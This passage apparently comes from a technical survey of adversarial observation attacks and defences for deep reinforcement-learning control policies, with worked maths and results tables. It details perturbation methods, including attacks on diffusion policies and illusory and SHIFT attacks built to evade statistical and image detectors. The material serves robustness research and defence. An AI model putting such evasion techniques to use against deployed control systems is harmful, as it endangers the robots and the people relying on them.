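For two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ, the Bhattacharyya distance is

⅛ (μ(s̃) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s̃) − μ(s)).

If the covariance doesn't depend on the observation, the KL divergence is the same expression with ½ in place of ⅛, so the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of it. The two gradients then differ only in length. PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the signs of the gradient, so from the same starting point both objectives produce identical perturbations at every step. In that case, DAPGD differs from the MAD attack only in how it searches. MAD already compared whole distributions, although Duan and colleagues describe earlier attacks as relying on sampled or most likely actions.

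If the covariance changes, the two measures differ. When the standard deviation of the noise on one torque doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the mean stays the same, the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.11. The KL divergence is 0.32 or 0.81, depending on which distribution comes first.

Duan and colleagues do not say whether their agents' covariance depended on the state. Many standard versions of TRPO learn a single covariance for all states. On the Button task, the Bhattacharyya distance gave a lower reward than the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and the Wasserstein distance at every number of iterations. With a fixed covariance, the Bhattacharyya, KL and Jensen-Shannon measures should produce the same perturbations, and any difference in reward between them would be due to chance. The main results fit this explanation on two of the three tasks, Goal and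 Circle, where DAPGD and TPGD gave nearly equal results.

The experiment supports comparing distributions instead of draws from them. On Circle, both attacks that compare distributions reduced the reward to about 33.5, while ordinary PGD left it at 40.9.

The published pseudocode for DAPGD also seems to contain an error. After each gradient step, the perturbed observation s* should return to the ball by

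s* ← s + clip(s* − s, −ε, ε).

The printed line has s* where the first s on the right should be. The line therefore adds the clipped perturbation to an observation that already contains it, which doubles any perturbation within the budget. With a budget of 0.1, a reading could move by more than 5 after 50 steps if the gradient kept the same sign. The experiments probably used the correct version, because a perturbation 50 times too large is unlikely to have given almost the same results as TPGD.

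### Averaging a critic over the noise

An attacker who has a critic can aim for low returns directly. For a stochastic victim, the natural objective is the average Q over the actions the victim might draw:

minimise E[ Q(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(·|s̃), over all s̃ in B_ε(s).

Sun and colleagues write the lowest-Q attack in this general form, but note that researchers usually apply it to deterministic agents. For a Gaussian policy, each draw equals the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal number z. The attacker draws a set of z values once, keeps them for the whole search, and averages the gradient of Q over them, so the objective doesn't change at random between steps. With too few draws, though, the attacker may find a perturbation that does harm only for those values.

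If the attacker can influence the noise, this objective accounts for damage that matching the mean ignores. The attacker could make the robot shake without changing its intended movement. Near the best torque, the return usually falls with the square of the error, so raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the return as much, on average, as moving the mean by 0.28.

### Squashed Gaussians

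A Gaussian can produce torques outside the motor's range. PPO agents usually clip them. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common training method, passes each draw u through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The resulting policy is a squashed Gaussian. For one torque, its density is

π(a) = N(artanh a; μ, σ²) / (1 − a²),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. In the usual version of SAC, the network outputs a standard deviation as well as a mean for every state, so the attacker can affect both.

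Squashing actions with tanh makes the KL divergence a poor guide to how much the torques change. Because tanh is invertible, it changes neither the KL divergence nor the Bhattacharyya distance between two Gaussians. With a standard deviation of 0.5, moving μ from 0 to 1 and moving it from 3 to 4 both give a KL divergence of 2. But the first shift raises the typical torque from 0 to 0.76, and the second raises it only from 0.995 to 0.999. An attacker who maximises KL may therefore waste the perturbation budget on motors that are already near full torque.

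Matching a target also becomes ambiguous, because the torque the robot would use without noise differs from its average torque with noise. If μ = 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the first is tanh(μ), or 0.76, and the second is only about 0.55. An attacker should target whichever one matches the way the robot acts. The KL divergence from a squashed Gaussian to an ordinary Gaussian around â has no simple formula, so the attacker has to estimate it from samples. In the reverse direction, the divergence is infinite, because the ordinary Gaussian gives positive probability to torques that the squashed one can never produce.

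### Diffusion policies

All these formulas require a density that the attacker can write down, which a diffusion policy doesn't provide. To produce an action, the policy starts from random noise and runs a neural network many times, removing a little of the noise on each pass. The network receives the observation every time. The output is typically a sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out the first few before computing a new sequence.

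A diffusion policy can represent several good solutions at once. If a robot arm can reach around an obstacle on the left or on the right, a diffusion policy can sample either path, while a Gaussian policy has to centre on one of them or on a useless compromise between them. The mean of a diffusion policy's actions may therefore be an action the robot would never take, so it makes little sense for an attacker to match that mean to a target.

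Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, present what they describe as the first set of white-box attacks on diffusion policies that act on camera images. The victim policies learned by imitating human demonstrations and never received a reward, so they have no critic for the attacker to use.

The obvious attack is to run the whole policy on the perturbed image and minimise the distance between its actions and a target sequence. That requires gradients through every denoising pass, which is slow, and the random noise changes the result each time. Chen and colleagues use the loss from the policy's training instead. During training, one adds random noise e to a demonstrated action sequence τ, and the network learns to predict e from the noisy sequence, the noise level k and the image I. The loss is

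‖ê(τ + e, k, I) − e‖²,

where ê is the network's prediction. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To steer the robot towards a target sequence, the attacker puts that sequence in place of τ and minimises the loss, so that the network treats the target as if it were a correct demonstration. To make the robot fail in any way at all, the attacker uses a good sequence and maximises the loss. Each gradient requires only one pass through the network.

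When averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, the loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on −log π(τ|I), the negative log of the missing density. Minimising it for a target therefore serves much the same purpose as raising the target's probability did in the early attacks on Atari agents.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Lift, where a simulated arm has to pick up a block. They ran 50 episodes per attack, with 50 PGD steps per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The eight-pass version replaces the policy's full denoising process with a shorter one when computing the gradient.

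| Attack | Seconds per attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Random noise | – | 100% |
| Whole policy, untargeted | 70 | 100% |
| Whole policy, targeted | 67 | 52% |
| Eight passes, untargeted | 6.5 | 90% |
| Eight passes, targeted | 5.8 | 24% |
| Training loss, untargeted | 1.8 | 62% |
| Training loss, targeted | 1.3 | 2% |

Using the training loss was faster and more effective, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the policy's randomness weakens attacks on its final output. The targeted attack was far stronger than the untargeted one with every method. One possible reason is that an untargeted attack makes a single good sequence less likely but leaves the policy free to choose another good one, which a targeted attack does not. They used a crude target, a sequence in which every number is 1 on the normalised scale.

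Even 1.3 seconds is too slow outside a simulator, which can be paused, because a real robot has to react several times a second. Chen and colleagues therefore also computed a single perturbation in advance from the training images and added it to every frame. The next table gives results for policies that learned from skilled demonstrators. It reports success rates for Lift and for Can, a pick-and-place task. For PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked area, it reports the share of the area covered.

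| Attack | PushT | Can | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Random noise | 66% | 88% | 100% |
| In advance, untargeted | 39% | 10% | 80% |
| In advance, targeted | 46% | 8% | 94% |
| For each image, untargeted | 19% | 2% | 62% |
| For each image, targeted | 10% | 0% | 2% |

On Can, the fixed perturbation worked nearly as well as a new one for each image. On Lift it had much less effect, and naming a target didn't help. A perturbation computed in advance needs no calculation while the robot is moving, so it is the more practical threat where it works.

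These budgets are much larger than the ones that defeated Atari agents. A change of 0.03 is about eight brightness levels on an 8-bit image. In a separate test on Lift, the policy's success rate fell as the attack took more steps. It was 94% after 10 PGD steps, 80% after 20 and 66% after 50, and was still falling at 50. A tester who stopped at 10 steps would have found the policy almost unaffected.

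Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works by fooling the encoder, the part of the network that summarises the image. They found that successful perturbations changed the summary far more than random noise did. But the image affects the actions only through the encoder, so any successful attack has to change the summary, and the measurement doesn't show that the encoder is weaker than the rest of the network. The measurement does help explain why the policy's randomness offers so little protection. The encoder adds no noise of its own, so a distorted summary misleads the network on every denoising pass, whatever noise the policy started from.

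They also tested patches, which are small images placed on the table in view of the camera. A patch can change each pixel by any amount, but it covers only about 5% of the image. On Can, an optimised patch lowered one policy's success rate from 98% to 16%, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 90%. On Toolhang, where the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, a random-noise patch alone cut one policy's success rate from 86% to 12%, and the optimised patch cut it to 2%.

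## Perturbation sets other than a fixed ball at every step, 2021 to 2026

Most of the observation attacks described so far let the attacker choose any perturbation from a ball of radius ε at every time step, regardless of earlier perturbations. Walker2d's policy computes new torques about every 8 milliseconds, so an attacker with ε = 0.05 can make a reading 0.05 too high and, 8 milliseconds later, 0.05 too low. Few sensor faults behave like this. A badly calibrated sensor is always off by the same amount, and a drifting sensor's error changes slowly. An intruder who controls the link between the sensors and the policy could send any values, so limiting the perturbation to ε makes sense only if the intruder wants to avoid detection, and a norm is a crude measure of what a monitor would detect.

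Since 2021, researchers have proposed several other limits on the attacker's perturbations. Some allow only a subset of the attacks possible within the fixed ball, so a policy that withstands every attack in the ball also withstands these. Others allow perturbations outside the ball, which guarantees for the ball do not cover.

### One perturbation for every observation

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues make the attacker add the same perturbation r to every observation:

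ŝ_t = s_t + r for every t, with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

This removes the search at each step. The attacker computes r in advance, as follows:

1. Record one episode of the victim's behaviour.
2. Keep the states in which the choice of action matters most, judged by how much the victim's Q-values differ.
3. Go through these states. Wherever adding r does not yet change the action, add the smallest extra change that does, and clip the result to the ball.
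4. Repeat until r changes the action in 95% of the states.

When the actions are torques, almost any perturbation r changes the action, so Tekgul and colleagues instead require r to lower the critic's estimate V(s + r) by a set margin.

On Walker2d, computing the perturbation r took 8.75 seconds, and adding it took 0.03 milliseconds per step. Computing a fresh FGSM perturbation took 0.31 milliseconds, which also fits easily into the 7.9 milliseconds available. If each gradient took as long, 50 steps of PGD would take about 15 milliseconds, so speed is a reason to avoid longer searches but not FGSM.

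The stronger objection to FGSM concerns memory. The Atari policies receive the last four frames, and FGSM perturbs all four together, although the agent has already stored the older ones. An attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory hardly needs adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation avoids this because the attacker adds it to each frame as it arrives. (The Walker2d policy receives only the current readings, so the objection doesn't apply there.)

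Adding a single pattern (a universal perturbation) with ε = 0.01 to every frame cut a DQN agent's score from 21 to −19.8 in Pong and from 34 to 4 in Freeway. A defence called Visual Foresight predicts each frame from earlier ones and uses the prediction if the real frame looks suspicious. With this defence, the agent kept its full Pong score of 21 under FGSM but scored only 0.4 under the universal perturbation, perhaps because the earlier frames contained the same pattern.

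Reusing one perturbation at every step tends to weaken the attack, which is easy to see when the effects are roughly linear. Let g_t be the gradient of the predicted return with respect to the readings at step t. A fresh perturbation at each step lowers the predicted return by ε times the average of ‖g_t‖₁. A fixed one lowers it by at most ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the average gradient, which is never larger than the average of the norms. For example, if raising a reading lowers the return as the left foot lands but raises it as the right foot lands, the two effects of a fixed perturbation cancel.

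Tekgul and colleagues found that attacks based on V needed an ε of at least 0.2 to be effective on Walker2d and Humanoid, four times Robust Sarsa's budget on Walker2d. FGSM also needed an ε this large, so the requirement probably has more to do with the weak objective than with reusing perturbations.

An attacker who can choose a new perturbation from the ε-ball at every step can also repeat the same one, which is equivalent to a constant sensor error of up to ε. Testing against the full ball may therefore overestimate the harm from poor calibration, but it can't underestimate that harm if it finds the true worst case.

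### One budget for the whole episode

An attacker with a fresh allowance at every step has no reason to save any of it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the total over the episode:

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + … + ‖δ_T‖₂²) ≤ B,

where δ_t is the perturbation at step t. The attacker now has to decide when to spend the budget, as in the look-ahead attack on actions.

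Suppose a perturbation of length 1 at step t lowers the return by c_t, and the damage is proportional to the length. The most damaging attack then makes the length of each perturbation proportional to c_t, for a total damage of B√(c₁² + … + c_T²). If c_t is 1 on 99 steps and 10 on one critical step, the total is 14.1B. Equal perturbations at every step would do 10.9B, and using the whole budget on the critical step would do 10B.

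A real attacker doesn't know the later values of c_t. For DDPG agents, Kumar and colleagues solve

minimise Q(s, π(s + δ)) + λ‖δ‖₂²

at each step. The constant λ acts as a price on the budget. If Q is roughly linear in δ, the solution has length c_t/(2λ), which matches the best plan when λ is right. They tried three values and reported the strongest attack.

They also proved a guarantee against every attack within the budget. Their defence, policy smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each reading before the policy receives it. If the agent's return exceeds some threshold with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack with budget B it does so with probability at least

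Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 0.87 for B = 0.5σ, 0.74 for B = σ and 0.36 for B = 2σ.

The proof is difficult because the attacker can observe the effects of earlier noise and adapt. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, adapting is no better than using the whole budget on one reading at the first step. The guarantee is tight because a task could exist whose outcome depends entirely on whether that one noisy reading exceeds a threshold.

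The guarantee concerns the total reward and doesn't require any action to stay the same, so it suits continuous actions. The test with continuous actions used a version of Mountain Car in which a DDPG agent earns 1 for reaching its destination within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Even if every episode succeeded, they could establish only that p is at least about 0.9997, and the guaranteed success rate would fall to one half at B = 3.4σ. More noise extends the guarantee to larger budgets but makes the agent's readings less accurate.

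In Cart-pole and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed agents were guaranteed more reward than undefended agents earned under attack. Kumar and colleagues don't claim this for Mountain Car. Their attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allows, and they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed finding a lower bound on the mean total reward directly by optimisation.

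The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The theorem allows one early perturbation to ruin everything afterwards, but in Pong each point depends only loosely on the previous one. The budget needed to affect every point grows with the square root of the number of points, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not.

Long robot episodes have the same problem. An ℓ∞ attack that moves all 17 of Walker2d's readings by 0.05 for 1,000 steps has a total ℓ2 size of 6.5. The noise σ would have to be 6.5 to cover this attack with p = 0.99 and a guarantee of about 0.91. That is more than six standard deviations of each normalised reading, too much noise for any policy to walk. A per-step ε means the same thing in an episode of any length, so it is easier to compare across tasks.

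### Limits on how fast the perturbation can change

Liang and colleagues object that robust training usually treats disturbances at different times as independent, although real ones tend to persist. They introduced temporally coupled perturbations, which limit how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. A simple version of the constraint is

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ_t − δ_{t−1}‖ ≤ κ.

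If κ = 0, the perturbation stays constant throughout the episode. If κ is at least 2ε, the second limit has no effect, and the attacker can choose any perturbation in the ε-ball at each step.

For an ℓ∞ norm, the single-step problem is no harder than before. PGD only has to clip each reading's perturbation to the overlap of two intervals, from −ε to ε and from δ_{t−1} − κ to δ_{t−1} + κ. Planning is harder, because the options at the next step depend on the present choice. The worst-case value must therefore take the previous perturbation as an input. For a deterministic victim,

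Ṽ(s, δ) = min E[R + γṼ(s', δ')], with the minimum over ‖δ'‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ' − δ‖ ≤ κ,

where the robot takes the action π(s + δ'). For Walker2d, a learned attacker would need 34 numbers as input instead of 17.

A myopic attacker can do badly under this limit. Suppose ε is 0.1, κ is 0.02 and the perturbation of one reading is currently 0.1. At each of the next nine steps, a perturbation of δ lowers the return by δ. At the tenth step, when the foot lands, it raises the return by 20δ, so only a negative perturbation does harm.

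| Attacker | Perturbation over nine steps | Perturbation at the tenth | Total loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.1 throughout | 0.08 | 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7 |
| Planning | Falls steadily from 0.08 to −0.08 | −0.1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The myopic attacker does a little harm at each of the first nine steps, but then can't reverse the perturbation in time and ends up helping the robot. If it could have chosen any perturbation in the ball at each step, regardless of the previous one, it would have switched to −0.1 at the tenth step.

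Liang and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which neither the agent nor the attacker has full information, and train both towards an approximate equilibrium. They report greater robustness on continuous-control tasks under both coupled and independent perturbations.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from PA-AD's developers, compared the two kinds of attack directly in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, though in a game with discrete actions. They attacked a defended Freeway agent with an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255. The agent scored 29.0 under the ordinary PA-AD attack and 28.5 under a temporally coupled version, with standard deviations of about 1. The defence limited the effect of both attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the coupling weakens an attack.

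Every coupled perturbation also lies within the ball allowed at each step, so a bound proven for the ball covers it. Training against the ball does not guarantee the same coverage, because the attackers used in training are imperfect. An agent trained against rapidly changing perturbations may never have encountered one that pushes in the same direction for a hundred steps. Results for coupled attacks must also report κ, the limit on how much the perturbation can change per step, and its meaning depends on the control frequency. A κ of 0.02 allows the perturbation to drift twice as fast at 100 steps per second as at 50.

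### Perturbations that no statistical test could detect

Illusory attacks, which Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, replace the norm with a condition on what the victim observes over time. As Sun, Liu and colleagues describe it, the perturbed trajectory must follow the same distribution as a normal one. For an episode of T steps, this can be written as

P_attack(o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T) = P_normal(o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T),

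where o_t is the observation the victim receives and a_t is its action. If the equality holds, no test on the victim's own observations and actions can distinguish an attack from normal operation. The attacker can't solve this one step at a time, because each false observation has to fit everything the victim has already observed and done.

The three-state example of Zhang and colleagues illustrates the difference. Suppose moving on from state 3 leads back to state 1, and the agent is equally likely to start in any state. The strongest attack reduces the agent's value from 100 to 0, but it is easy to detect because an agent that starts in state 2 sees state 1, moves on, and sees state 1 again, which never happens without an attack.

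An undetectable attacker can shift every label by one, showing state 2 for state 1, state 3 for state 2 and state 1 for state 3. The agent then observes the same sequences as usual, at the same frequencies. If it starts in state 1 or 3, it ends up staying in state 1 and earns nothing. If it starts in state 2, it observes state 3, so it stays in state 2 and earns the full 100. The average value falls to 33, the lowest any undetectable attack can achieve here.

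For a robot, this condition rules out some small perturbations and allows some large ones. In a simulator without random noise, the previous state and the torques determine each set of readings. A monitor with an accurate model of the physics could therefore detect an error of 0.05 that changes sign at every step, even though the error is well inside the norm ball. It would accept a consistent recording of normal walking while the real robot was lying on the floor.

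The condition is also much harder to check than a norm limit, which anyone can verify by subtracting two vectors. Comparing distributions over trajectories of 1,000 steps requires an accurate model or a very large amount of data. Sun, Liu and colleagues report that illusory attacks do not scale to images, and that an agent can detect such a false trajectory if it gets even one true observation in time.

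### False images that look real

Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that norm-bounded attacks on images rarely change what an image shows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255, an attack adds visible noise to a street scene but leaves the pedestrians in place. Newer defences can therefore use a diffusion model to remove the noise and recover the true image. SHIFT, the attack Sun, Liu and colleagues propose, can generate a noise-free image of the same street without the pedestrians.

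They limit the false image by its distance from any image the environment could really produce:

min ‖ŝ − s'‖₂ ≤ d, with the minimum over all s' in S*,

where S* is the set of states that some policy can reach. The true image doesn't appear in this constraint, so the false one can be very different from it. Additional conditions describe whether the image fits the preceding ones and how far it departs from the truth. Nobody can list S* for a driving simulator, so SHIFT approximates it with a diffusion model trained on normal episodes.

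The model starts from random noise and turns it into a plausible next image in five denoising passes. At each pass, the attack also does the following:

- It follows the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) to move the image towards one that makes the victim choose a bad action.
- It lowers the image's reconstruction error under an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore normal images. A high error suggests an unrealistic image.

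SHIFT-O generates an image that fits the true history. SHIFT-I generates one that fits the false history the victim has already seen, so it can build an imaginary episode, much like an illusory attack.

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested SHIFT on a PPO agent with continuous actions in Highway, a driving task. The table shows average returns with and without DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state.

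| Attack | No defence | With DMBP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| MAD | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| SHIFT-O, every step | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| SHIFT-O, a quarter of steps | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| SHIFT-I, every step | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| SHIFT-I, a quarter of steps | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Without a defence, MAD was nearly as strong as SHIFT-O, so an attacker doesn't need to change an image's meaning to defeat an ordinary agent. SHIFT-O had a clear advantage only when the agent removed noise. SHIFT-I seems remarkably effective when it is labelled as attacking only a quarter of the steps, but that label is misleading because SHIFT-I keeps showing the victim images from the imaginary episode between attacks, whereas SHIFT-O shows the true ones.

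The evidence that the images are realistic is mixed. In Freeway, SHIFT's images had a reconstruction error of about 1.0, compared with 3.5 for PGD with a budget of 1/255, but SHIFT lowers this error while generating the image, so the comparison favours it. A more convincing test used a detector of diffusion-generated images, which flagged 98% of the model's ordinary Pong images but only 3% to 4% of SHIFT's. Two detectors of abrupt changes between frames also missed SHIFT, though they missed PGD and PA-AD at 1/255 as well.

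Generating an image takes about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as ten steps of PGD. Sun, Liu and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but a game running at 60 frames per second shows 12 frames in that time.

A more basic reason to keep the norm ball for testing policies is that a small perturbation usually leaves a pedestrian at a crossing visible, so a better policy could have stopped. If the victim instead receives a realistic image of an empty crossing, driving on is the right decision given that input. The crash then exposes a weakness in the camera system, and training could not teach the policy to avoid it from that image alone. This argument for the norm ball weakens as the ball grows, since a large enough perturbation can also erase the pedestrian.

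### Limiting the attack by the reward that remains obtainable

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, base the limit on this concern. They want to train robust agents, and an agent learns nothing from an attack that makes its task impossible. A fixed ε is too large on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross, where even a small error may be fatal, and too small on open ground, where the attacker could hide almost everything without doing much harm.

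They allow an attack ξ only if an agent that adapts to it can still obtain a fraction α of the value at stake:

Q*_ξ(s,a) ≥ Q*_worst(s,a) + α [Q*(s,a) − Q*_worst(s,a)].

Here Q* is the best achievable value without an attack, Q*_ξ is the best achievable under ξ, and Q*_worst is the best achievable under the strongest attack in some larger set. If the value is 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, α = 0.6 allows only attacks under which a value of at least 68 is still achievable. Setting α to 1 allows only attacks that do not lower the value a fully adapted agent can achieve, and setting it to 0 allows every attack in the larger set.

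Checking this condition exactly would require finding the best policy for every attack. Schott and colleagues therefore separate the direction of the perturbation from its size η. The direction comes from a single gradient step that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), scaled to an ℓ2 length of η. To choose the size, they train a critic that takes η as an extra input and predicts the return. At each step, the attacker tries 40 sizes, starting at 0.3 and shrinking by a quarter each time, and finds the largest that keeps the predicted return above the threshold. It then draws the size it uses at random, usually below that value but occasionally as high as 0.5, so that the critic also learns about strong attacks.

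The method uses a delayed copy of the agent being trained instead of the best adapted policy. The condition therefore preserves a fraction of that copy's predicted return, and α is a tuning parameter with no guarantee.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions, by fine-tuning a trained SAC agent for 30 million steps with three random seeds. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with a constant η were robust mainly to attacks of that size. Drawing η at random from a fixed range gave broader protection, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns without an attack and at every attack size tested.

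The method adapts the attack to the agent. This is useful for training but makes α a poor unit for comparing agents, because the same α permits different perturbations for different tasks, critics and stages of training. Schott and colleagues compared their trained agents by attacking all of them within the same series of fixed ℓ2 budgets.

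## Bounds on the worst case and tests of robust agents, 2020 to 2026

Schott and colleagues measured robustness by attacking their agents, as most researchers do. Such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case harm, since a stronger attack may exist. An upper bound requires enclosing the set of reachable actions in a larger set that is easier to compute, then finding the worst action in that larger set. The true worst case lies between the two bounds. A wide gap can come from a weak attack, a loose enclosure or both.

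### Interval bounds through one layer

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute an enclosure. It replaces every number in the network with an interval and passes the intervals through one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and biases b have centres c and half-widths r, its outputs have

centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. After the linear layer usually comes an activation function such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neither function ever decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval.

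Take the linear policy from the discussion of target actions, in which the hip torque is twice the first reading and the knee torque is the sum of both readings. The true readings are (0, 0) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, so each input has centre 0 and half-width 0.1. The half-widths of the torques are

- 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the hip,
- 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the knee.

For every observation in the ball, both torques stay in the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If every pair of torques in that range is harmless in this state, no attack at this step can do harm.

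The box also limits the value. With the earlier critic, Q(a) = 0.2a₁ − a₂, the lowest value in the box is −0.24, at the torques (−0.2, 0.2). The attack that aimed at the worst action in the motors' full range reached only −0.04. A tester with just these two results would know that the lowest reachable value is between −0.24 and −0.04. (It is −0.16.)

A real critic is also a network, so the intervals have to pass through its layers too. The resulting bound applies to the critic's estimate of the return, and it holds for the actual return only if the critic is right about every action in the box, including the effects of later attacks.

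### Why the box is too large

The attacker cannot produce the torques (−0.2, 0.2), because a hip torque of −0.2 requires the first reading to be −0.1 and a knee torque of 0.2 requires it to be +0.1. Interval arithmetic bounds each torque separately and ignores that both depend on the same reading. The true reachable set is a parallelogram with half the area of the box.

Later layers add more errors. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for the sum runs from 0 to 2. But the sum never exceeds 1 because one of the terms is always zero, so the next layer receives an interval twice as wide as necessary.

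The errors also accumulate over time. If the box makes the worst action look 0.08 worse than it is at every step, as in the example, a value computed under continued attack with γ = 0.99 can be 8 too low.

Tighter methods, known as convex relaxations, track how each layer depends on the original readings. They give narrower ranges for the torques, but most defences then store only the highest and lowest values of each torque, and these limits again form a box.

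### Penalising sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues proposed two defences in 2020 along with their attacks. SA-PPO adds this penalty to PPO's training loss for every state s in the batch:

κ · max KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ), with the maximum over ŝ in B_ε(s).

SA-DDPG likewise penalises the maximum of the distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂, with κ setting the weight of the penalty. The defender therefore minimises the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. One way to estimate the maximum is a gradient search, which may miss the largest distance. The other is a convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the distance, so lowering that bound is certain to limit the distance.

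For any single state, the relaxation provably confines the torques to a certain box, but a guarantee on the return would have to come from the total-variation theorem. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected an error in that theorem's constant, which for γ = 0.99 only raises it from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward. More usefully, they replaced the largest distance over all states with the average over the states the robot visits without an attack, so a posture it never adopts no longer loosens the bound. The bound is still too loose to certify a walking robot, and the evidence that SA-PPO protects the return comes from tests.

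RADIAL, the defence proposed in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, uses the same kind of bounds to make the training loss pessimistic. Suppose the policy applied a knee torque of 0.5 during training, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker could have moved the mean anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. If the torque turned out better than average, RADIAL computes the loss with a mean of 0.2, which makes the torque about 90 times less likely than a mean of 0.5 would. If the torque turned out worse than average, RADIAL uses 0.5, the mean that makes it most likely.

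The resulting loss is an upper bound on the loss under any permitted perturbation of the recorded states. But the robot recorded those states without being attacked, and an attacked robot soon reaches other postures. For continuous actions, RADIAL therefore also lacks a proven lower bound on return, although it performs better in tests.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a further weakness of penalising sensitivity with an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. An agent on the route near the bomb may change its actions very little in response to false observations, but even a tiny deviation can kill it. The penalty gives the agent no reason to choose the other route.

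### A critic that expects attacks

WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, gives the agent such a reason. It trains an extra critic to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ min Q(s', a') ], with the minimum over a' in the reachable set A_ε(s').

For a deterministic policy, this is the worst case Zhang and colleagues had defined, with the attacker choosing among reachable actions instead of observations. Since the reachable set is hard to compute, WocaR-RL uses a box that contains it, obtained from a convex relaxation. The minimum over the box can't be higher than the minimum over the reachable set, so the exact solution of the equation with the box is a lower bound on the true worst-case value. The critic learns from transitions the agent has already recorded, without an attacker.

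WocaR-RL trains the agent to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. It also penalises sensitivity, more heavily in states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value.

Finding the minimum value is trivial when the actions are discrete. For continuous actions such as torques, WocaR-RL approximates it with 50 steps of gradient descent on the critic, which may stop at an action that isn't the worst and so give too high a value. The trained critic is itself only an approximate solution. The lower bound is therefore proven only for the equation's exact solution, and the critic's estimate for a robot may lie above or below the true worst case. On Walker2d and Ant, Liang and colleagues found that the estimates followed the same trend as the return under PA-AD, but the two are on different scales because training normalises the rewards.

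In tests on Walker2d, WocaR-RL kept 20% more reward under the strongest attack than PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker. WocaR-RL also needed only about half the training steps and time. The PA-ATLA robot had learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL robot lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suspect the hopping is partly due to overfitting to the attacker.

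### Passing whole sets through the policy

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) proved results about the return itself in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, though for simpler systems than Walker2d. They replaced boxes with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1.

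A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly. In the example, the result is the true parallelogram, with centre (0, 0) and generators (0.2, 0.1) and (0, 0.1), so its lowest value, −0.16, is correct. Layers such as ReLU require an approximation, which adds a generator for each neuron. Zonotopes don't always give tighter bounds than boxes. For the small network that outputs x and |x|, the usual approximation gives the correct range for |x|, 0 to 1, but its range for x is −1.5 to 1.5, which is wider than the −1 to 1 that plain intervals give.

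Training is based on DDPG. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Build the zonotope of all observations within ε of the true one.
2. Pass it through the actor to get a set containing every reachable action.
3. Apply the action at the centre of that set.
4. Update the actor so that the central action gets a higher value from the critic and the set of actions shrinks.

The size penalty is the logarithm of the set's width in each direction. A second version also passes the set through the critic and penalises the spread of predicted values. This version took three to five times as long to train as ordinary DDPG, while the actor-only version took less than twice as long.

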